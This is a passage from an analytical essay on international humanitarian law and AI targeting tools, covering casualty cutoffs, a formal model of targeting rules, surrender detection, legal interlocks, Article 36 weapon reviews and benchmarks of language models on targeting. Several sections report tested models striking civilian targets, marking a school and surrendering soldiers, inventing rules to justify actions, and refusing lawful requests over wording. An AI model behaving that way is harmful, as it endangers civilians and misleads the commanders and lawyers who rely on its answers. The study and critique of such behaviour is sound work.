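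She explains a cutoff's effect on decisions by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who knows that 10 deaths need no further approval may begin to regard 10 as acceptable, and may look less hard for ways to reduce deaths from 8 to 2. This is plausible, and psychologists have found anchoring in many settings, but the history cannot prove that targeting staffs behave this way. An experiment could test it by giving similar teams the same proposed attacks with a cutoff of 5, 10 or 30, or no cutoff, and comparing which attacks they approve and which precautions they consider.

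If anchoring pulls commanders towards whatever number they are given, a cutoff of zero should make them more careful than the law alone would, and Woods says it did. Dorsey's argument is therefore stronger against high cutoffs than against cutoffs in general, unless the objection is to the loss of legal reasoning itself.

Legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguishes software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate from software that only supplies information. She argues that the first kind is unfit for its purpose, however often its answers match a good commander's. It compares a case with patterns in its training data, while the law requires someone to consider the case on its own terms, compare things that have no common measure, and appreciate the value of the lives at stake. Her argument depends on whether the law requires a certain kind of reasoning or only certain results,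 not on how staffs behave. People who care mainly about results will reply that a commander's sincere deliberation does nothing for a civilian who is killed. Woodcock's reading fits the rule better, since the legal test is whether the decision was reasonable when the commander made it, not how the attack turned out.

A cutoff, however, amounts to a recommendation on proportionality only if staff treat "below 10" as meaning "proportionate". Woodcock's second argument, about software that supplies information, applies more directly. Unreliable, biased or opaque estimates can shape a commander's reasoning from the start, for instance by presenting the estimate of 8 without the one-in-five chance of 40. How much this displaces judgement depends on how the commander uses the estimate. A commander who asks where the 8 came from is still reasoning about the case, and may have better information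 than a predecessor who guessed.

### What the count leaves out

A casualty count covers only part of the harm in Article 51(5)(b), which also includes damage to civilian objects. A strike that is expected to destroy a town's water pump but kill nobody may have a casualty estimate of zero. Many lawyers would also include foreseeable later effects, such as disease from dirty water, though they disagree about how far along the chain of consequences a commander must look.

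The American procedure requires separate analysis of chemical releases, floods and other health hazards, and it includes power lines that serve civilians among the objects to protect. But the final rating still depends on casualties. If analysts can't find a way to spare a power line, and nothing else civilian is at risk, the attack receives a "low" rating, even if a hospital that depends on the line might lose its electricity.

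Lost homes and livelihoods are even harder to include in the number. Destroying an empty bakery and the empty apartments above it may cause no casualties, but families lose their homes, the baker loses an income and the neighbourhood loses a source of bread. A formula based on blast and fragments also omits severe psychological injury. Adding a separate score for each kind of harm would make the omissions more visible, but someone would then have to decide how many lost homes equal one death. A short written description of the likely effects on water, power, medical care and housing, alongside the casualty estimate, would give the commander more of the information the rule requires without converting those effects into an equivalent number of deaths.

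## Targeting law written as a formal model

A casualty cutoff does not account for military advantage. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, put both advantage and civilian harm into formulas, along with the other main tests of targeting law. To find out whether an autonomous weapon could follow international humanitarian law, they set out the modules it would need and the data each module would require.

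### The steps and the tests

One part of the model prepares the facts and may use machine learning. The other applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so that a reviewer can see which test an option failed. The device would work through these steps:

1. From intelligence about the situation, it lists the available options. An option is a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and delivery method.
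2. A distinction filter removes every option aimed at a protected person or object.
3. For each remaining option, the device predicts the possible results and their probabilities. It ignores results less likely than a threshold, t.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. The expected score of an option is the sum, over all results, of probability × score.
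5. It runs five tests, and ranks the options that pass them all by military advantage.

The tests are these:

- Choice of target (Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I). An option fails if another offers the same advantage with less civilian harm.
- Proportionality. An option passes if harm ≤ p × advantage, where p is a fixed coefficient.
- Minimisation. An option passes only if no other has a higher ratio of advantage to harm.
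- Goals. Each score must reach a minimum that the commander has set.
- Treaties. The option must not involve a forbidden weapon.

The article prints the proportionality formula differently, as advantage ≤ p × civilian score. The civilian score rises as civilian harm falls, so under the printed formula a greater military advantage makes an attack harder to approve. This is probably an error, since the rule described in the article's prose forbids attacks whose harm is excessive compared with the advantage.

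### An attack on a bridge

Suppose a force wants to stop ammunition reaching the enemy's guns. It scores advantage from 0 to 10 and measures harm in expected civilian deaths. It sets p at 1 and the minimum advantage at 5. Its state has banned cluster munitions, and the distinction filter has already removed an attack on a power station that serves only civilians. Destroying the bridge on the supply route scores 10, and a large bomb has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, so the expected advantage is 8.

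| Option | Expected advantage | Expected deaths | Advantage per death | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, large bomb, by day | 8 | 4 | 2 | Minimisation |
| Bridge, small bomb, at night | 6 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Ammunition depot beside a market | 8 | 12 | 0.7 | Choice of target, proportionality, minimisation |
| Bridge, cluster munition | 9 | 3 | 3 | Minimisation, treaties |

The model selects the small bomb at night, which seems sensible. But if the commander needs a surer result and raises the minimum advantage to 7, the small bomb fails the goals test. The large bomb still fails the minimisation test, because the formula compares it with every other option, including those that have failed another test. No option is left, although the large bomb may well be lawful.

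A developer could solve this by running the goals and treaties tests first, and the model would then choose the large bomb. That change would also settle the legal question of whether a weapon too weak for the commander's purpose still counts as a feasible alternative. In *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2025), Dorsey also treats the order as important, arguing that commanders must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. They might therefore have to look for options that the device did not list.

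Whether the depot passes the proportionality test depends on p. It fails at p = 1 and passes at p = 2, where 12 is less than 16. Neither Zurek and colleagues nor the treaty gives a value for p.

The scale of the scores can also hide a small chance of many deaths. Zurek and colleagues make the civilian score inversely proportional to harm. Consider an attack with an 80 per cent chance of killing one civilian and a 20 per cent chance of killing 40, which kills 8.8 on average. If the score is 1 divided by the number of deaths, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/40, or 0.805, about the same as for an attack that kills 1.2 people. The worse outcome contributes only 0.005 to that score. Zurek and colleagues leave the exact scale open, so a developer could choose a better one, but a lawyer who approved the words "inversely proportional" might not notice the problem.

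### What people still have to supply

| Input | What someone has to decide | Legal question it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and list of options | Which sources to use and which alternatives to consider | Whether the attacker took feasible precautions |
| Distinction filter | Which features show that a target is lawful | Distinction |
| Possible results and their probabilities | What might happen, and how likely it is | What harm the attacker should expect |
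| Threshold t | How unlikely a result must be before the device ignores it | What harm is foreseeable |
| Scoring functions | What counts as advantage or harm, and how much | The weight of each side of the proportionality rule |
| Coefficient p | How much harm a unit of advantage can justify | What "excessive" means |
| Commander's minimum scores | What the attack must achieve | Mostly a military question |
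| Forbidden weapons | Which treaties bind the state | Weapons law |

The model encodes some law. It fixes which tests apply, requires an option to pass all of them, and handles an outright ban on a weapon well. But most of the difficult judgement lies in setting the inputs. Zurek and colleagues largely accept this, saying that the key difficulty is evaluating advantage and harm, and that balancing them is easier. A commander could do the evaluation, or software could do it with a formula or a model trained on results that people have scored. Both rely on human judgement, though with software people may exercise it long before the attack.

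Their examples show why the scoring is hard. Every commander would rather cause 5 civilian deaths than 10, but commanders may disagree about whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Either answer can be legally reasonable, but a scoring function has to produce only one.

Expressing a judgement as an input can still be an improvement, because a lawyer can read "p = 1" and object to it, but can't read a weighting that exists only in a commander's head. But p stays the same in every case, however unusual, until somebody changes it.

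The model was designed for autonomous devices, but its modules can work separately. Zurek and colleagues mention a commander who uses the proportionality module as an adviser. For decision support, the explicit tests are probably the most useful part. They could alert staff when another target offers the same advantage with less harm. A commander could also enter scores for a case and see whether the result changes when p rises from 1 to 2. If it does, the case is close and deserves more thought. An autonomous device gives people no chance to reconsider a close case, because they have to settle its scoring rules and p before launch.

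However, explicit rules can make a system look more transparent than it is. A log entry reading "harm 4, limit 8, passed" shows that the predicted harm was below the limit, but not why a learned model predicted four deaths.

### Surrender and incapacity

Zurek and colleagues assume that the distinction filter works, and do not build one. Among the people it must protect are those who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as being in that position. A person qualifies who:

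- is in the enemy's power;
- clearly expresses an intention to surrender; or
- is unconscious, or so incapacitated by wounds or sickness that he cannot defend himself.

The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

A camera cannot detect an intention to surrender, so software would need proxies such as a white flag, raised hands or a dropped weapon. A soldier who drops a rifle may be surrendering, but may also have stumbled or be reaching for a grenade. Suppose 90 of every 100 soldiers who drop their weapons are surrendering when their unit is surrounded and has just heard a call to surrender, but only 20 of every 100 are in the middle of an assault. A detector that catches every dropped weapon would produce the same output in both situations. It would also fail to flag a badly wounded soldier whose rifle is still strapped to his chest.

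Vestner is more optimistic in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He cites trials in which software identified people who were surrendering. For the wounded, he points to a test of whether the person needs medical help and commits no hostile act. He expects that software will either disregard intention or deduce it from behaviour. Soldiers also have to deduce intention from behaviour, so it is not objectionable in itself for software to do so. But disregarding intention would change the rule, because surrender under Article 41 depends on it.

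Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that *hors de combat* status also depends on what each side can do to the other. They imagine a tank brigade that meets enemy foot soldiers in the desert. The soldiers have only rifles, which cannot harm the tanks, and no radio to call for help. They say these soldiers are arguably *hors de combat*. If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, however, the same soldiers are lawful targets because they can kill the infantry. The enemy soldiers would look identical in an image in both cases. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single standard can be programmed for all autonomous weapons, or even for one type, and that commanders must be able to change the criteria during an operation.

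Umbrello and Wood read Article 41 unusually broadly. Forces routinely bomb soldiers who can't fight back, and Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer to the example of a military train far behind the front, which an enemy may lawfully attack. But one can reject their view of the tank case and still accept that visible features alone don't determine a person's status.

Software could use the proxies more modestly, by stopping an attack and alerting a person whenever it detects a possible surrender or a motionless body. As with warnings about people near a target, it would only have to recognise grounds for doubt. An enemy might learn to trigger false alarms, so a force would need to test how often they occur.

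### Does AI make the law more objective?

Vestner argues that AI "mechanises" the targeting process, because decisions come to depend on data and algorithms, and that this in turn "objectivises" targeting law as a whole. Terms such as "doubt" and "excessive" leave commanders considerable discretion, but software needs precise parameters, so states must specify what the terms mean. Set levels of statistical certainty would then replace the standard of the reasonable commander.

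He suggests that a force might decide there is no legal doubt about an object once the system is 80 per cent certain that the object contributes to military action. He says this level could vary with the situation but could not be below 50 per cent. He also suggests that a precaution with less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm might count as unfeasible if it also caused a serious military disadvantage. For "excessive", he cites an earlier model by Zurek and others that gives numerical weights to factors such as ground gained, enemy morale and civilian life.

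Vestner expects the effects to spread beyond AI. It is simpler for an army to use the same definitions throughout, and allies who operate together will share theirs. If states agreed on common values, the law would become more determinate. He acknowledges that states may prefer to keep their freedom of action.

The claim that software forces people to choose parameters is convincing, but "objective" can mean either consistent or correct. An army that set p = 1 would always find the depot attack disproportionate, and one that set p = 2 would always find it proportionate. Both would be consistent, but nobody could tell from the numbers which had understood the law better. If the probabilities are accurate, one in five objects that exactly meet an 80 per cent threshold is not a military objective, and someone still has to defend accepting that risk. People outside the army also cannot challenge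 a parameter that it keeps secret.

### Techno-legal tinkering

Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, reaches a less optimistic conclusion from 16 interviews between 2022 and 2024, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners. By "techno-legal tinkering" she means the constant modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of AI models, which also shapes legal norms. Software engineers already adjust systems at the front when performance fluctuates, and they need to, because training data rarely match battlefield conditions. But the promise of a better next version can make the current version's faults seem acceptable, and over time this shifts what commanders regard as reasonable.

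Suppose a model misses camouflaged vehicles, and an engineer lowers its threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 so that it finds them. Operators get used to acting on detections they would not have seen before. The force now accepts more doubt about its targets, perhaps without any lawyer considering the change. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that updated systems usually cannot be tested adequately, and that a small change to the code can have large consequences.

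She also examined attempts to build "reasonableness" into software, including by surveying the public about what is reasonable. She concludes that these attempts do not produce objective or reasonable outputs. Developers make subjective choices when they select data and design a model, and authority passes from commanders to developers. In the Lieber Institute's *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), she argues that a decision's reasonableness depends on the whole arrangement of analysts, tools and procedures as well as on the commander. People are encouraged to question a system when it offers several courses of action and discouraged when it gives a single answer. By that standard, the Zurek model would need changing before staff used it as an adviser, because its minimisation test leaves only one option unless there is a tie.

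People can mistake a model's confidence score for a legal finding. An image model may label an object "tank" with a confidence of 0.9. A researcher interviewed by the Asser Institute explained that in law, confidence might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, while in machine learning the score is a statistical estimate that the object is a tank. Even a reliable score doesn't show whether the crew has surrendered. The score may also be unreliable. When a model reports 0.9, it may be right nine times in ten in clear weather but only half the time in fog.

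Klonowska found that militaries struggle to interpret these scores and that users often find them frustrating. Some militaries have therefore experimented with setting a threshold in advance, so that users are less likely to reject the system. This may make the display easier to use, but if it shows only the label, an object scored 0.81 looks the same as one scored 0.99, and the operator may not know there was any doubt. Klonowska concludes that a score can't be translated directly into a legal degree of doubt, which is hard to reconcile with Vestner's 80 per cent.

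Both authors think technical parameters influence how armed forces apply the law, but they disagree about whether the result is greater clarity or a gradual acceptance of uncertainty. Sixteen interviews can show how practitioners adapt to unreliable tools, but not how often this has changed a decision to attack. They are also weaker evidence that the legal standard itself has changed. It could eventually change, because courts judge a commander partly by what other reasonable commanders would do, and those commanders will be using the same tools.

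### Legal rules in the system's architecture

Under some recent proposals, software would check each action against written rules before allowing it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering every AI system to an identified person or organisation. For military systems, planners would pair paragraphs of the rules of engagement and the mission plan with machine-readable clauses. A component called a legal interlock would then allow an action, block it or refer it to a named officer, and record the result. In their example, a search-and-rescue drone carries some clauses on a dedicated chip, which blocks forbidden manoeuvres even when the drone has lost contact with its base.

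Under this design, if an engineer retrained a model after its legal review, the system could detect the change and suspend the model's authority to act, but it could not determine whether the change was an improvement.

The architecture does much less to interpret the law. People still have to write the clauses, and a clause that permits attacks only on military objectives can't be applied until some other source identifies those objectives. Blycha and colleagues also propose that the interlock refuse data whose origin or integrity it cannot verify. That check would not have saved the school in Minab, because the false label came from the official database and nobody had tampered with it. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they disclose patent applications on the architecture, which give its promoters a commercial interest.

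Civilian systems have an easier task because a rule such as a speed limit is already a number, and a vehicle can measure its speed. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) links a vehicle's movements to machine-readable rules, such as traffic laws, and to a model of the system's own uncertainty. Targeting software could also act more cautiously when uncertainty is high, but it would still need a sound way to measure that uncertainty.

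Translating legal language into code also introduces errors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a language model that drafted formal rules from English. Three of the four translations the system accepted had errors in meaning that produced no warning. In another part of the work, the errors were in the tests rather than the rules. The reversed proportionality formula in the Zurek article shows that specialists can make similar mistakes, and software would apply such a formula exactly as written. Before using any encoded rule, a force should run it on cases whose answers lawyers have already agreed on. These should include pairs that differ only in military advantage, since one such pair would have exposed the reversed formula.

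These architectures work best for rules that software can check without interpreting the law, such as the area and duration of a mission, the approval of a named officer or the age of a database entry. For example, an interlock could refuse target labels older than a set limit, and a refusal is harder to ignore than the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike.

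## Language models tested on targeting law

Formal models and legal interlocks require people to write the law as code. Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and Claude, seem to remove that step. A staff officer can type a question in plain English, attach the intelligence, and get a recommended target with a legal explanation.

### Proxies nobody chose

For a classifier such as Lavender, someone defined the category, however loosely, by labelling examples. A language model's developer instead trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. Nobody defines "military objective" by labelling examples or decides which features will stand for it. If the model calls a building a military objective, that answer may depend on a watchtower mentioned in the file, the word "compound", or how its training text described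 similar places. A force can write its own criteria into the prompt, the text it gives the model, but can't be sure they will determine the answer.

The model will also give legal reasons for its recommendation, but it generates them in the same way as the recommendation itself, so they are not necessarily an account of how it reached it. Reasons written before the recommendation can influence it, because each new word depends on the words before it, but they may have no effect, and reasons written afterwards cannot have caused it. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models reason before choosing a military action in *WARBENCH*, violations became less common, although the written legal reasoning did not always change the choice. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR 2025* that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action.

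An operator can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose a model recommends striking a warehouse, and the stated reason is that trucks carrying rockets use it. If the operator deletes every mention of the trucks from the file and the model still recommends the strike, the trucks were not essential to the recommendation. Other facts in the file might justify the strike on their own, so the operator would have to delete those too, separately and together.

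### Language models in targeting software

*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that American forces used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. This is consistent with The Decoder's report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested targets. The public accounts don't reveal what prompts staff used, which files the models received, or whether anyone asked the models about the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists other American projects, including Thunderforge, which uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in war games. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other analysis systems. A faulty model in Maven could therefore affect many users, who would have fewer other systems to check it against.

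Suppliers have set some limits, mostly on autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in them, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the best current systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, as quoted in The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in March. Google's classified agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Fudan University, citing Reuters. Under the agreement, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI has also agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems.

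None of these reported limits would stop a model from ranking targets for a person to approve. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the companies' "red lines" distract from this use. They add that the tests companies run before selling a model do not cover international law or military decision support. Outside researchers have done most of the published testing.

### The Red Lines benchmark

Drinkall's October 2025 benchmark covers three models that are now old: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, both released in 2024, and Google's Gemini-2.5, released in 2025.

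Each run simulates an air war among six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. It opens with a surprise attack by Oceana on its neighbour Eastland. For 14 days, each country chooses up to three actions a day from a list of 30 and gives its reasoning in fewer than 30 words. Another copy of the model summarises the consequences for the next day. Fifteen of the actions are strikes, divided equally among military, dual-use and civilian targets. The rest include patrols, sanctions and peace talks. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, with ten runs set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for 90 runs in total.

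The benchmark has four metrics:

| Metric | Calculation | Legal or policy source |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian target rate | Civilian strikes ÷ number of runs | Distinction |
| Dual-use target rate | Dual-use strikes ÷ number of runs | Need to assess status, proportionality and precautions |
| Mean simulated casualty value | Total casualty value of dual-use and civilian strikes ÷ number of those strikes | American casualty cutoffs |
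| Maximum simulated casualty value | Highest value in each run, averaged over all runs | American casualty cutoffs |

All three models selected civilian targets:

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
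| Mean casualty value, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was clearly worse than Gemini-2.5 on civilian strikes, but the differences in dual-use strikes could be due to chance. LLaMA-3.1 also had a higher maximum casualty value than GPT-4o. The models' behaviour worsened as the war went on, which would not show up in a test made of separate questions. The daily share of runs that included a civilian strike averaged 2.5 per cent over the first four days and 25.3 per cent over the last five.

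In each run, six countries can take up to three actions a day for 14 days, or 252 in total. If they used all 252 and chose at random, about 42 would be civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 made less than a tenth as many, so the models largely avoided civilian targets, but not reliably enough for a commander to trust them. Drinkall did not test people in the same simulation, so the results can't show whether officers would do better.

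### How well the metrics match the law

The civilian target rate matches the law best. The law prohibits attacking civilian objects, and the list of actions describes the hospital strike, for example, as ending emergency care for the area, without suggesting any military use. Even one such choice is a warning, whatever the average. But the list already classifies every object, so the metric measures whether a model selects targets described as civilian. Those are much easier to avoid than civilian targets whose files describe them as military, so a model with a perfect score could still have recommended striking the school in Minab.

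One table includes a commercial airport among the civilian targets, while the full list of actions has a school instead. This inconsistency matters legally because an airport can become a military objective if an air force uses it.

The dual-use rate is a weaker proxy. As Drinkall notes, the law has no dual-use category, and an object is either a military objective or not. A railway station used to move troops to the front may be a lawful target, so a careful commander could still have a high dual-use rate. The metric mainly counts how often a target would need a legal assessment.

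The casualty values are even further from the law. They are based on the idea of the American casualty cutoff and, like it, leave out military advantage. Drinkall set each value by averaging the deaths in three of the deadliest attacks on that type of target in a conflict database. The hospital's value of 210 comes from attacks that killed 471, 100 and 60 people. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, although bombing a weapons factory can kill civilians nearby.

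The mean can also improve when a model does more harm. A model that strikes only one residential area, valued at 221, has a mean of 221. If it also strikes 19 bridges, valued at 5 each, the total rises to 316 but the mean falls to about 16. Reporting the total for each run would avoid this problem.

The published prompts don't include the casualty values, so a model's choice of the railway station doesn't directly show that it would accept 30 deaths. Drinkall presents the values as a way to compare models, which is more defensible than using them to measure how much harm a model will tolerate. The prompts don't mention the law either, although they tell the model to treat its decisions as if they affected human lives. A military would probably add its rules of engagement, and the models might then behave better. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged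 aggression.

### Tests of newer models

A model's knowledge of the rules is a poor predictor of whether it will follow them. Johns and colleagues wrote 519 multiple-choice questions from American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. One question is about what limits an attack expected to kill or injure 15 civilians, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule. Models scored between 81 and 95 per cent. GPT-4o shared first place with 95.4 per cent, but it struck civilian targets in about a third of its Red Lines runs. Newer models also do well in exams. Faculty at the US Army War College gave several 2026 models the college's final oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them.

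WARBENCH tests more directly how models apply the law. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a plan. Military lawyers wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used them to grade the plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the situations that tested it, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total, which suggests that the open standard of proportionality was harder to follow than the clear prohibitions. Two of the leading models were also graders, so they helped to grade their own plans.

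Having the models reason first raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. But every model complied more often than it named the relevant legal constraint (92.0 against 90.4 per cent for Claude), so at least some lawful plans probably came without the legal reason that would justify them.

In the most recent test, described in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI asked models to mark targets in drone pictures, most of them computer-generated. It reports that the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Vals AI also gave models satellite images of Minab from before the strike. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models given the same instructions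 never did. Vals AI cautions that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law or performance in real military work. Anthropic replied that the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards.

The Minab result is relevant to the checks that Central Command added to Maven after the strike, because a model used for a second opinion can repeat the database's error even when it works from recent images. However, the testers asked for targets, and a model might have classified the building correctly if they had asked whether it was a school. A force should therefore test models with the exact question its staff will use.

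### Wording and the gap with operations

Legally irrelevant changes in wording can alter the output. When the testers at Vals AI reframed the task but kept the subject of the images the same, the three OpenAI models marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials. In Red Lines, Gemini-2.5 made 82 per cent more dual-use strikes when the same war was set in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea, although most other regional differences were small or uncertain. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to make some models refuse lawful requests. The commercial models in WARBENCH all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused those from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent.

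Commanders also work with incomplete and conflicting reports. When Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the information in each scenario, Claude's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74. When they replaced the same share with contradictory reports, it fell to 0.48. Models tended to follow one version and ignore the conflict. The score covers factors such as timing and target choice, so it does not show how far legal compliance fell. But a model that ignores a contradiction could easily miss a note that a military building has become a school.

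Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests should cover the whole socio-technical system, including the data, the display, the operators and the pace of work. They cite a Pentagon claim that new tools, among them a civilian-environment layer for Maven, cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. They point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. A useful test would also count the schools and clinics that staff missed with and without the tools.

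### Legal advice or a second look

Good benchmark scores would not justify relying on a model for legal advice. If Claude's 92 per cent held for a list of 1,000 targets that each raised one legal issue, 80 recommendations would break the law. A lawyer could not tell from the stated reasons which 80 were wrong. Real lists may contain easier cases, but the files may also be worse. Thirty runs or 136 scenarios are also too few to rule out a rare but disastrous error.

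Using a model to flag issues that lawyers have missed is easier to justify. Li and colleagues had five models judge whether 27 plans were lawful and compared their answers with those of human experts. The reported percentages imply that 14 plans were unlawful. Without checklists, the models missed 37 per cent of the unlawful plans on average and wrongly objected to 20 per cent of the lawful ones. With the experts' checklists, they missed 16 per cent and wrongly objected to 6 per cent. The sample is tiny, but the improvement suggests that a force should ask a model specific questions, such as whether the file shows the building's present use, not just whether the attack is legal.

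Whether flagging helps also depends on how lawyers use the flags. Suppose lawyers working alone miss 10 of every 100 unlawful plans. If they keep reading every file and the model independently catches 84 per cent of what they miss, fewer than two get through. If they read only the files the model flags, at least 16 get through, which is worse than having no model. A force could require lawyers to record their own view before the flags appear, and could slip files with known violations into the queue to check that they still read unflagged files.

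## Article 36 reviews: testing proxies before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether they can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, so a review can begin while developers are still choosing a proxy.

### Who must review, and who does

A state must carry out the review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state has to establish whether the Protocol, or other international law that binds it, would forbid every use of the item or only certain uses. If every use would be unlawful, the state may not field it. If only some uses would be, the reviewer sets limits on its use. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it distinguishes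 combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the first set of conditions.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, but few appear to comply. Buchan cites a 2019 article that put the number of countries known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20. The true number may be higher, because that figure is old and states usually keep their reviews secret. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can also seldom tell whether a state reviewed a particular targeting tool, or how thoroughly.

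Israel and the United States are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that custom requires them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that the duty is arguably customary and so binds these states too. Buchan sees a difficulty in that argument because so many parties to the treaty seem to ignore the duty. He relies on the general obligation in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, which in his view requires every state to review a weapon before fielding it. But that obligation doesn't extend to the study and development phases. This matters for a learned proxy because developers have already chosen the data and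 labels by the time the software is ready for the field, and changing them is expensive.

The treaty leaves states free to decide who conducts the review. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would have the technical help needed for complex AI. A state that buys software can't rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review. Britain, for example, reviews equipment that another country's forces already use.

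### Does decision-support software count?

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Blanchard and Bruun write that autonomous weapons clearly fall under Article 36, but that it is less clear whether decision support does, because it informs a person's legal assessment rather than carrying out the attack. They add that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

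Klonowska's *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in the 2020 volume of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*, argues that such software can shape an attack without firing anything. From the way states use the three terms, she derives four criteria. A state should review an item if it:

- poses a challenge to the application of IHL;
- is integral to military decision-making;
- has a significant impact on military operations; and
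- contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

An item has to meet all four conditions. Software that schedules lorry repairs would probably fail the first. Lavender would meet all of them if officers used its scores in the way they described.

Buchan reaches the same result through the word "means", which under a common definition covers equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". By that test, software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate doesn't need a review, but Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" need one because they help operators find targets. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC treats decision support as a means of warfare when it is part of a weapon platform, and as a method when it influences how forces use their weapons. A commentary published by the ICRC (2022) draws a similar line for cyber tools,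 including those that turn information into active disruption but not those that only collect it.

A duty to review every tool that informs attacks would cover paper maps, telephones and spreadsheets, and could soon become a formality. Klonowska's criteria reduce this problem, although "significant" and "critical" are open to interpretation. The United States avoids the problem by reviewing only weapons and weapon systems. But even a narrow approach can include some software. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor that is a critical component of it.

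The case for reviewing targeting software is stronger. If Article 36 did not cover it, a state would have to review an image model inside an autonomous weapon but could skip reviewing the same model in a decision-support tool, even if the operator approves nearly everything it flags. The boundary between decision support and weapons can also move. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire-control systems so that the software can cue a weapon for the user.

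The software would need testing even if Article 36 did not cover it. Wolf reads Article 57 as requiring those who plan an attack to establish the software's rate of false positives. Article 36 would require the same scrutiny earlier, from the state that builds or buys the software.

An early review can still miss faults that develop later. The target database behind the Minab strike arguably meets Klonowska's four criteria. But it dates from the 1980s, and no reviewer then could have found a label that probably became false around 2016. A reviewer could, however, have asked how staff would learn that a building's use had changed.

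### What reviewers would examine

Suppose a force plans to buy software that uses satellite images and traffic records to flag buildings as ammunition stores. A review of the proxy would cover the following points.

| Subject | In the example |
|---|---|
| Legal criterion | Whether the building's present use contributes effectively to military action. The software can't assess the military advantage of destroying it, so a commander must. |
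| Features, and the reasons for them | Lorries arriving at night, guards and a reinforced roof, because armies often move ammunition after dark and protect it. Bakeries and banks share some of these features. |
| Sources of the labels | Whether the training examples came from inspections on the ground or from old database entries |
| Threshold | A score of 0.8, and how many more stores and civilian buildings a score of 0.7 would add |
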